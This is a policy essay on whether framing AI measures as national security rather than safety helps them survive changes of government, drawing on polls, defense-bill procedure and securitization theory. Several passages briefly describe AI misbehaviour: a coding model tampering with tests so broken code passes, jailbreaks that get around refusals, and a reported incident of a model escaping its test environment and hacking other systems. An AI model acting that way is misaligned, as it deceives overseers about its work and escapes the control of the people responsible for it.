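# National security framing versus safety framing as a route to durable AI governance

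## The argument for a national security frame, and the terms it needs

Governments began building programs around the most capable AI systems in 2023. That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the same year it set up an institute to test advanced models. President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department soon had its own testing institute. Officials presented much of this work as safety policy. By January 2025 both countries had new governments, and President Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. Supporters of the work started to ask whether another justification would protect it better, and many settled on national security.

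The public reason that politicians or officials give for a measure is its frame: national security, safety, rights or competitiveness. A measure is whatever a government acts through, whether a law, an executive order, an agency, a program, a budget line or an agreement. Durability is whether the measure continues after control of government passes to another party or leader. National security, in this debate, usually takes in competition with China and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids. With those words the argument runs:

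1. Control of government changes hands, so a lasting measure must at some point come under people who did not create it.
2. New governments tend to undo what they associate with their opponents.
3. Politicians of both main parties claim national security as their own concern, whereas safety, rights and ethics in AI have come to look like the causes of one side.
4. Therefore a measure lasts longer, other things equal, if its supporters justify it by national security than if they justify it by safety, rights or ethics.

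The conclusion compares the same measure under two justifications, national security and safety. It describes only a tendency, so a single example can't prove or refute it, whether a security program survives or a new president scraps it.

### Who made the case

The advice to change vocabulary spread among AI safety advocates around the November 2024 US election. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay that followed the February 2025 Paris AI summit, the policy writer Anton Leicht reported a "growing consensus" in favor of "learning to speak Republican", perhaps by presenting AI safety as AI security. Leicht thought this was a mistake.

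Miles Brundage's *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* illustrates the new language. Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, wanted the government to watch AI development closely, as safety advocates long had, but his stated reason was that AI systems should be "robust and safe tools that secure American dominance". Brookings, in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, urged the Trump administration to keep the testing institute and focus it on specific, realistic risks to national security and public safety. The London defense think tank RUSI suggested in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that international governance focused more tightly on security risks might be more practical than the summits' broad agenda.

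Lawyers and officials made a different argument, that much national security policy carries over from one president to the next. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Zach Shaw (2025) tried to predict which parts of the Biden White House's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security Trump would keep. The memorandum gave agencies more than 80 compulsory assignments. Shaw wrote that national security had traditionally shown "a significant degree of continuity between administrations". Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, made a similar forecast in a December 2024 interview, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published as *International AI Policy* (2024). He expected "far more continuity than not continuity" and said that the main ideas were not particularly partisan, though he foresaw disagreement over AI in the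 domestic agencies. Buchanan was speaking of his own administration's work, which is a reason to discount his optimism a little.

Shaw's forecast is more useful because it treats each provision separately. He expected the clauses on bias and discrimination to go first, and the directives against Chinese and other foreign AI efforts to stay or grow. He was less sure about the clauses on testing models for safety and trustworthiness. They might survive because they imposed no duties on companies and focused on national security, or Republicans who wanted less emphasis on risk might remove them. All of these provisions were in the same document, under the same national security frame, yet Shaw expected their fates to differ with their content. If he was right, a document's framing only partly determines which of its provisions last.

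The policy analyst Dean Ball offered a different diagnosis in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional just after the election. He argued that the Biden administration had bundled technical risk with equity, the environment and civil liberties, and that this had turned many Republicans against AI safety, some to the point of wanting to close the US institute. His remedy was to study the major risks, hire good technical people and leave the other issues out. This does not require renaming safety as security, and a measure could in principle gain Republican support from the narrower scope alone.

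The advocates read the new administration's vocabulary correctly. In February 2025, *How AI safety is dying in government* (Axios, 2025) listed innovation, national security and competition as the forces behind White House AI policy. Sixteen months later, *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) found that the policy still focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than on wider safety concerns. But nearly all the American advice concerned a single handover, from a Democratic president to a Republican one. To be durable, a frame that suits incoming Republicans also has to suit the Democrats who come after them, and the advocates said much less about that.

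### Where the argument is open to doubt

Leicht accepted that politicians recoil from their opponents' projects, a reflex he described as "isn't this exactly what the other guys wanted last year". But he doubted that a new name would overcome it. If a head of AI security asks Congress to limit the release of open models and warns about loss of control, he wrote, lawmakers will soon notice that the same person used to be the head of AI safety and asked for the same things. In his view, the agenda has to change before a new name can signal the change.

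The dispute probably depends mainly on whether new governments react to how a measure is described or to who is behind it and what it does. If they react to the description, advocates can protect a measure by describing it differently. Otherwise, a new description achieves little, and advocates can protect the measure only by giving something up. The measure that survives is then different from the one they started with, so the comparison in the conclusion above no longer holds the measure constant.

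The premise that security belongs to neither party is also weaker than it looks, because until recently safety belonged to neither party. Shaw recalls that Trump's 2019 executive order treated safety and security concerns as barriers to AI adoption and called for technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. His 2020 order told agencies that the AI they used should be safe, secure and resilient. Biden at first took a similar approach. Safety became partisan within about five years, largely because one administration made it prominent and the other side ran against it. The same could happen to AI security after a Republican White House has spent some years making it the center of its policy.

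### Safety and security

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before AI. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out the usual division in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the people and things around it, typically by accident, while security work protects the system itself from people who want to damage or exploit it. Officials make much the same distinction in nuclear negotiations and treaties, where safety has meant preventing accidents and security has meant stopping malicious actors, and the legal frameworks for the two have developed separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses the testing institute, also treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

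The distinction affects how specialists reason about risk. Accidents follow fairly stable frequencies, so a safety engineer with enough past data can estimate how often a fault will occur. An attacker, however, looks for rare faults and triggers them on purpose. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident may happen every time once an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. Security specialists therefore prefer to plan for the worst case.

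AI blurs the line between safety and security. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Breaking the guardrail is a security failure, but if the user then hurts someone with the answer, the harm to the outside world is a safety concern. Some of these users are not much of an adversary either. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. The word "safety" was also already used loosely in politics. Tech Policy Press, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, called it a "malleable term" that had covered national security, cybersecurity and disinformation along with the fear of AI slipping out of human control. Officials now describe as security some of the work they were already doing under the name "safety".

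National security has a different meaning again. A security engineer protects the model, while a national security official protects the country and may see the model as a target, a weapon or an asset. Both have a problem if a foreign agency steals a model. But if a lone attacker uses an intact model to help design a pathogen, the official has an urgent problem even though nobody has tampered with the system. A reader who commented on Leicht's essay explained the political difference well, saying that people who speak of safety are asking what harm we might do to others, whereas those who speak of security are asking what others might do to us. The security question doesn't easily cover harm that a government or company does to its own public. Experts made this point to Axios in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), warning that a narrow definition of safety as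 security could leave out bias in AI decisions.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system for attacks, weapons or crime. In November 2026 the British prime minister told a parliamentary committee that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The authorities had not yet identified who was responsible.

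Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It can arise when developers specify an objective incompletely, as Qi and colleagues mention. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests and leave the code broken.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. At the same committee hearing, the Associated Press reported, the prime minister relayed a warning about this from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

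Misuse fits a security frame most easily because it involves a hostile person. Misalignment involves no attacker, and the fault lies in a product that a friendly company built in good faith. Loss of control could follow from misalignment, or from an attacker who sets a capable system loose. Advocates who want a security frame to cover all three have to persuade officials to treat an accident as a threat. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

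### What it means for a measure to last

A measure's legal form, whether a statute, regulation, executive order, presidential memorandum or voluntary agreement, determines who can end it and how difficult that is. Repealing a US statute requires a vote of both houses of Congress, and the president can veto the repeal. An agency ordinarily has to go through a formal rulemaking to withdraw a regulation. A president can revoke a predecessor's memorandum without asking Congress, as Shaw explains, and the same holds for executive orders. A company can generally leave a voluntary agreement. A measure's frame does not determine its legal form. Biden's AI memorandum had a national security frame, but the next president could cancel it on his first day. The US testing institute, as Brookings noted, existed only on a temporary basis within NIST.

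A measure survives in name if the body or rule still exists. It survives in function if it still does the work its creators intended, with the money, staff and powers to do it. Either can happen without the other. Shaw describes a president who has not yet rescinded a memorandum but informally tells agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it, so that work stops while the text stays in force. A government may also close a body but keep its people. Brundage observed that the US institute had only about ten research scientists, whom the administration could easily move to another part of government. Both the American and the British institute have since changed their names, so counting surviving names would be misleading.

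### The changes of control that serve as tests

| Date | Office | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | US presidency | Barack Obama (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
| January 2021 | US presidency | Donald Trump (Republican) | Joe Biden (Democrat) |
| July 2024 | UK government | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Keir Starmer (Labour) |
| January 2025 | US presidency | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
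| July 2026 | UK prime minister | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Andy Burnham (Labour) |
| January 2027 | US Congress, both houses | Republican majorities | Democratic majorities |

These tests differ in strength. The 2017 handover came before any government had a policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, so it is evidence only about older security programs such as cybersecurity and biodefense. The 2021 handover is also evidence about the first Trump administration's AI orders and its technology restrictions on China. New governments began inheriting institutions built for frontier AI only in 2024.

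Burnham's arrival is a weak test, because a prime minister who succeeds a party colleague has no opponents' policies to undo. He took over on July 20, 2026, after Starmer resigned. Labour stayed in power without a general election, and the next one need not come until 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026). Burnham was still in office on November 30, when the Prime Minister's Office published his appeal that humans "must always retain control over AI systems" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

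The change in Congress is a different kind of partial test. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but Trump keeps his executive powers and his veto, as the National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) points out. The new majorities can investigate and bargain over budgets, but they cannot revoke a presidential order by themselves. The best test of the claim would be a Democratic president inheriting the second Trump administration's security-framed AI measures, which cannot happen before January 2029.

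## How a security frame is supposed to keep a measure alive

A frame affects a measure's survival only if it changes what somebody does. It might change how a new president judges the measure, which bill Congress attaches it to, who lobbies for it, how closely a court examines it, or how many people notice it. The case for a security frame rests on these five routes, and each can fail separately. All five work only if officials already regard AI as a security matter. Securitization theory describes how an issue acquires that status.

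### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with standing, such as a head of government, declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts the declaration. The government can then take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The size of the danger doesn't decide whether this happens. In most countries road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, but governments treat only terrorism as a security threat.

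With AI, a president, a company executive or a researcher may declare the threat. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), for example, reports that Paul Christiano, then the new head of AI safety at the US testing institute, saw a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. It argues that the federal government should prepare for AI emergencies, as it already does for terrorism, wars and pandemics. The threat may be to the country, its infrastructure or humanity as a whole, and officials whose job is to defend a country will probably respond most readily to the first two.

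The audience includes members of Congress, agency heads and voters. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist talk of threats less when they have no direct experience of the technology. Someone who uses a chatbot at work can weigh a warning against their own impression, but hardly anyone has experience of an autonomous cyber weapon. The argument is conceptual, but if it is right, advocates will find it easier to securitize military AI than consumer products.

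The exceptional measures already include visa limits on Chinese AI researchers, which *High vs. Low AGI* counts as a result of successful securitization. But safety advocates mostly want ordinary measures, such as a testing institute with a steady budget. They hope to get the attention a security threat attracts while avoiding emergency politics.

The theory explains how a measure begins better than how it lasts. Opponents can challenge an exceptional measure once the emergency seems to be over, and a new president can declare a different threat. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, focus more on the daily routines of security agencies. Their approach is more useful for thinking about durability, because a routine can continue without anyone declaring the threat again.

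### What governments mean by AI safety

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined what happens to AI after governments securitize it. They collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their program linked terms that appeared together within a moving 15-word window, producing a network of terms for each jurisdiction.

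Guo and Zhang used three measures. Degree centrality measures how many other terms a term is linked to, and they took it as a sign of what a government sees as the problem. Eigenvector centrality is high for terms linked to other well-connected terms, and they took this as a sign of where a government acts. To find the terms closest to "safety", they used normalized pointwise mutual information, which is log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −log p(x,y), where p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x and p(x,y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if two terms appear together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

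| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Rank of "security" among terms close to "safety" | 2nd (0.319) | 10th (0.154) | same word |

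Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU certifies AI as a product, the United States tries to make AI systems reliable, and China treats AI as social infrastructure to be kept stable. Persuading officials that AI is a threat therefore doesn't determine what they will do, since they tend to use the institutions they already have. The American result also suggests that advocates who switch to security language are using "safety" in a different sense from the usual one in official texts.

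The American evidence is thin, though. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two terms nearest to "safety" in the study, each appear in only 15 windows. If the window advances one word at a time, a single use of a word appears in exactly 15 windows, so each count probably reflects one mention. "Security" appears in 285 windows, which implies at least 19 mentions, so its low rank is harder to dismiss. The study also pools the last Biden years with the first years of Trump's second term, so it can't show whether the vocabulary changed at the handover. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what agencies do.

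### Acceptance by the leaders of both parties

Advocates of a security frame usually expect it to protect a measure when leadership changes. New leaders are less likely to repeal a measure if they have often used its justification themselves, so officials carry on with the work.

There are recent signs of such agreement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both wanted limits on AI chip sales to China in the year-end defense bill. In December 2026 Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. He presented it as a way to compete with China and thanked its Democratic sponsors by name, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). But the White House also promised construction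 jobs and lower utility bills, so support for the law can't be credited to competition with China alone.

Leaders who agree about a threat can still disagree about a measure. In 2025 Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies claim AI chips before any went to China. Eastland recalls in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, the chipmaker, lobbied against it with White House support, and that negotiators removed it from the defense bill. The same White House had made competition with China a central theme of its AI policy. The word "safety" does not always keep Republicans away, either. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with a Republican among its three chairs.

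### A place in the annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the Defense Department and authorizes its spending. It is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counted fiscal year 2025 as the 64th in a row with an NDAA, and the next one became law on December 18, 2025. Sponsors who can't get a vote on a separate bill therefore try to attach it to the NDAA. If they succeed, their measure becomes a statute, which the next president can't revoke alone.

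A security frame helps a proposal get into the NDAA, but many measures have entered without one. The law for fiscal year 2026 included survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Those benefits have the same legal protection as a provision on missiles.

The NDAA also succeeds in large part because of procedure. Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, drew on interviews with congressional staff and others who had worked on the bill. She found that House subcommittee leaders from both parties must approve amendments at the subcommittee stage, and that staff generally leave out policy provisions their counterparts in the other party oppose. She doubts that national security alone produces this cooperation. The House Intelligence Committee handles similarly important matters, but its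 members were bitterly divided over the investigation into Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia.

The same procedure removes ambitious proposals. When the House and Senate pass different versions, negotiators meet in private to reconcile them and, according to Chuzi, drop whatever one chamber would find controversial. Small provisions do better, and Congress enacted 87 of them on the Defense Department's energy use between fiscal years 2004 and 2013, which together reduced the department's consumption. An AI measure that enters the NDAA this way may survive because it requires little.

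Eastland reported that by early December 2026 the negotiators and the relevant committee chairs had cleared three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The package still needed final votes, and that year's bill had divided the parties more than usual. Only six House Democrats voted for the House version in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Senate Democrats had blocked debate a week earlier, and their leader cited the bill's overall funding and Trump's military actions involving Iran.

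Putting an AI measure in the defense bill can also narrow its scope. The House version would create a program to report and analyze AI incidents, but only for Defense Department systems, as MeriTalk notes, so it would not cover hospitals or banks. The NDAA also does not provide money, which has to come from a separate law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the bill's procedure calls the NDAA a "fairly reliable indicator" of what Congress will later fund, but a program could be included in it and still get no budget.

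### Committees and contractors with a stake

A program in a defense or intelligence agency gains supporters who have reasons to keep it. Committee members take credit for it, contractors earn money from it, and the contractors' employees vote. Chuzi found that some professional staff on the armed services committees keep their jobs when the leadership changes, so somebody in Congress still understands the program after its founders have left. If a new president asks for less money for the program, these supporters can try to restore the funding.

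Congress has the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request for areas it considers critical, including munitions, drones and shipbuilding. The committee also complains that fiscal year 2025 was the first that the armed forces spent entirely under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that carries earlier funding forward. Such a law tends to keep existing programs going and hold back new ones, so an AI program benefits only if it is already running.

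Contractors defend their revenue, however, and some security measures cost them revenue. In a law for fiscal year 2015, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending contract money on Russian rocket engines. An American company that used the engines had a large factory in Alabama. In December 2015, Chuzi recounts, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama put a clause that effectively lifted the ban into a 2,000-page spending bill, which senators saw two days before the vote. Despite its clear security purpose, the ban lasted only about a year. A program that pays companies to test AI models may gain similar defenders, but a rule that limits what companies can sell is likely to attract opponents.

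Congress also moves to undo what it has set up. It had made the Space Development Agency a semi-independent office with special purchasing powers. In 2026 both chambers' defense bills proposed to abolish the agency, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Senate version would fold it into a new purchasing structure, so some of its work might continue.

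### Presidential authority and deferential courts

Presidents can do more without Congress when they act in the name of national security. Laws on sanctions, export controls and emergencies give them broad powers, and agencies do not have to invite public comment on rules that concern military or foreign affairs. Judges are also reluctant to question a president's view of a threat. An AI measure that uses these powers can take effect within weeks and may be hard to defeat in court.

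Judicial deference on national security can protect a policy from its opponents in court, but not from the next president, who has the same powers. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, largely because it accepted his national security justification. Biden revoked them on his first day in office. A successor who cites national security as the reason for a reversal can expect deference too.

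Policy can change direction without a new president or a vote in Congress. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November 2026 the department tightened a separate part of the controls, issuing an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

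### Low public visibility

Opponents can't campaign against a program they don't know about, and much defense legislation is hard for outsiders to follow. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages, the Senate Armed Services Committee normally drafts its version in closed session, and committees may add a classified annex to their reports. A small AI program in such a bill might last through several changes of government without anyone senior deciding whether to keep it.

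POGO's *Why NDAA is much bigger than just defense budget* gives an example from outside AI. The watchdog group objected to a land exchange that would allow mining on land sacred to Native Americans. Senators John McCain and Jeff Flake had put the exchange into the defense bill, and POGO says it survived because Congress had to pass the bill. A petition and coverage in The New York Times came late.

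Obscurity also makes a program easier to end. If a president stops a classified program for testing AI models, the researchers and companies that relied on its results may not find out, and no newspaper will report it. An informal order to stop work, of the kind Shaw describes, would be especially hard to detect. A secret program therefore depends on the few legislators and officials who know about it. If they leave or lose interest, it has no public supporters to replace them.

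### What each route predicts

Only acceptance by both parties depends directly on how leaders describe a measure. The other routes also depend on its legal form, its budget or its secrecy, and a safety measure with the same features might last just as long. A fair test would therefore compare measures that differ in little besides their frame.

| Route | What should happen if it works | What would count against it |
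|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by both parties | New leaders keep a security-framed measure and drop a similar safety-framed one with the same legal form | They keep both or drop both |
| The annual defense bill | Security-framed AI proposals survive the final negotiations more often than similar safety-framed ones, and later governments carry them out | Negotiators remove both kinds equally often, or the provisions become law but get no money |
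| Committees and contractors | Congress restores money when a president proposes cuts, especially where many contractors benefit | Funding falls as soon as a president asks for less |
| Presidential authority and deferential courts | Measures start quickly and survive lawsuits, but a new president can change them just as fast | Courts block them as often as other executive measures |
| Low public visibility | Obscure programs outlast similar publicized ones, and those that end do so without protest | Publicized programs last as long or longer |

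## How voters and legislators respond to security and safety arguments

The argument for a security frame depends on the assumption that more people in both parties will accept a measure if its supporters justify it by national security. Researchers could test this by describing the same AI measure to all participants, giving half a national security reason and half a safety reason, and comparing support by party. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from tests of campaign messages, polls with separate questions about security and safety, and an older experiment on state legislators.

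### Tests of messages

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff report that they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They randomly varied whether each email told a story, offered expert information or, as a control, gave only background on the think tank. The stories and expert information emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. They measured engagement by clicks on links, webinar registrations and attendance. Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control group and expert information by 28 percent, and legislators responded to ethics as much as to competition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts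 are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party.

The result counts against the idea that legislators will listen to arguments about China but not about ethics. It is weaker evidence about support for legislation, since a legislator who clicks on a link may still vote against the bill. The study also dates from late 2021, before the parties had taken sides on AI safety, and its ethical stories were about harms such as wrongful arrest, which are very different from loss of control over AI.

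Campaigners have run more recent tests on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last.

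Weapons of mass destruction is the theme closest to a national security frame, so its lead over existential risk gives advocates of that frame some support. But it appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and messages about everyday harms ranked higher. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so a message can finish last even among people who agree with all of them, and the ranking doesn't measure support for any policy.

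Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

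Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and did not randomly assign people to versions, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the incident. Still, the story that made catastrophic risk plausible to conservatives involved no foreign enemy. Conservatives did worry more than liberals about China, particularly that it would get chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them favored a binding international agreement. Liberal and conservative participants supported the six policies in the script, including federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

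### Security and safety questions in the same poll

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute campaigns for caution on AI, but it published its questions in full, and they include both security and safety wordings.

| What voters supported | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
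| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Export controls on AI for adversary nations | 64% | 61% | 72% |
| Cybersecurity rules to keep foreign governments out of AI companies | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Government-led rather than company-led safety standards | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 87% | 82% |

The top two rows come closest to comparing the two frames. The testing question mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the review question compared AI to "other products that could affect public safety". Republicans supported the two proposals about equally. Democrats' support was eight points lower for testing than for the review, so the gap between the parties was nine points on testing and two points on the review. If the security wording caused this difference, it reduced support among Democrats without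 raising it among Republicans.

That assumption is doubtful, because everyone answered both questions, and the proposals and the critics' arguments differed between them. One proposal described tests that the federal government was already running with companies, and some Democrats may have distrusted the Trump administration to run them. The full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also shows that the national security question ended by asking about "government safety testing". The high figure for loss of control is likely inflated too, because that question asked people to agree with a statement and gave no argument against it.

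Republicans supported security proposals more than Democrats did across much of the poll. The gap was wider for one of the bills on chipmaking equipment, which 77 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats supported, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*. An exception was a question that asked respondents to choose between developers' freedom to innovate and keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies", on which 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans chose the latter. Most Democrats also back the security proposals, so a security frame would not make a measure unpopular with them, but it doesn't seem to bring the parties closer together.

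The word "safe" does not put off Republican voters either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, polled 750 of them in May. When offered the views of two Trump officials, 71 percent sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to "make sure that things stay safe", and 12 percent sided with David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who wanted to "let the private sector cook". The share who wanted the law to require "independent security testing" of the most advanced systems was also 71 percent.

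### Safety against speed, and against China

Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would hand the lead in AI to China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz put this trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Support was weaker among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. An earlier survey by the same firm, Change Research, found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Voters seem to want both stricter rules and a lead over China, with most giving priority to the rules.

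Other pollsters report similar results. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness, found that Americans want the country to advance in AI while keeping "rules for AI safety and data security". Majorities also favored independent expert testing and cooperation with other countries, and only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI independently. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants such guardrails, commissioned the poll, which is a reason for some caution.

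These polls distinguish support for safety from support for security less clearly than their headlines suggest. Gallup's wording combines safety and data security. In 2024, TIME reported that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the pollster had defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll likewise described a "safety review" as a check for cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure. Voters chose caution over speed, but they understood caution partly as protection from enemies. Pollsters seldom asked them to choose between safety and security as reasons for caution.

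The public supports American leadership in AI, but not overwhelmingly. In a spring 2025 survey by the research organization RAND, 37 percent of respondents rated it as "critical", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Even some conservatives doubt that politicians can win votes by citing China to oppose regulation. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* says that telling voters that beating China means removing state protections for jobs, electricity prices and children is "not a winning message".

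### What legislators do

Politicians answer to voters, but they decide whether a measure survives a change of government, and they are more divided over AI than the public is. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills in June 2026. She judged nearly 70 percent of the Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats generally critical. Under 15 percent of each party held the other party's typical view. Mathur acknowledges that the sorting was subjective, and she moved about a dozen Democrats to a "mixed" category after their offices objected.

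The Republicans she quotes already use security language, often to argue for building faster. Representative Andy Barr called AI an economic competitiveness issue, "a national security issue, and a China issue". Roll Call found both parties using the race with China to justify very different policies. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that by late June, supporters of AI were splitting over whether national security concerns outweighed the need to keep American companies ahead of Chinese rivals. A legislator who accepts that AI is a security matter may therefore conclude either that the government should test models before release or that it should not interfere.

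Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. When asked to weigh innovation against social and ethical risks, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called the risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans. The response rate was about 2 percent, so the figures are rough.

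Their case studies are more informative. One covers a 2019 Idaho bill on the algorithms that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. But legislators had also deleted the requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias. The new argument came with a weaker bill, as Leicht expects of attempts to rename AI safety.

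Legislators' support may also depend on who argues for a bill. In 2021, Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote, after civil rights and consumer groups testified for it and insurers testified against it. A year later, a law restricting facial recognition won more Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance law. Academics were the largest group of witnesses at its hearings, and all six supported it.

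### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of a candidate for Congress. It also reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers.

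The exit poll question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI, and a voter who wanted a data center for the jobs might have too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. The ballot measures are evidence of opposition to data centers, but they are little evidence of how voters view pre-deployment evaluation.

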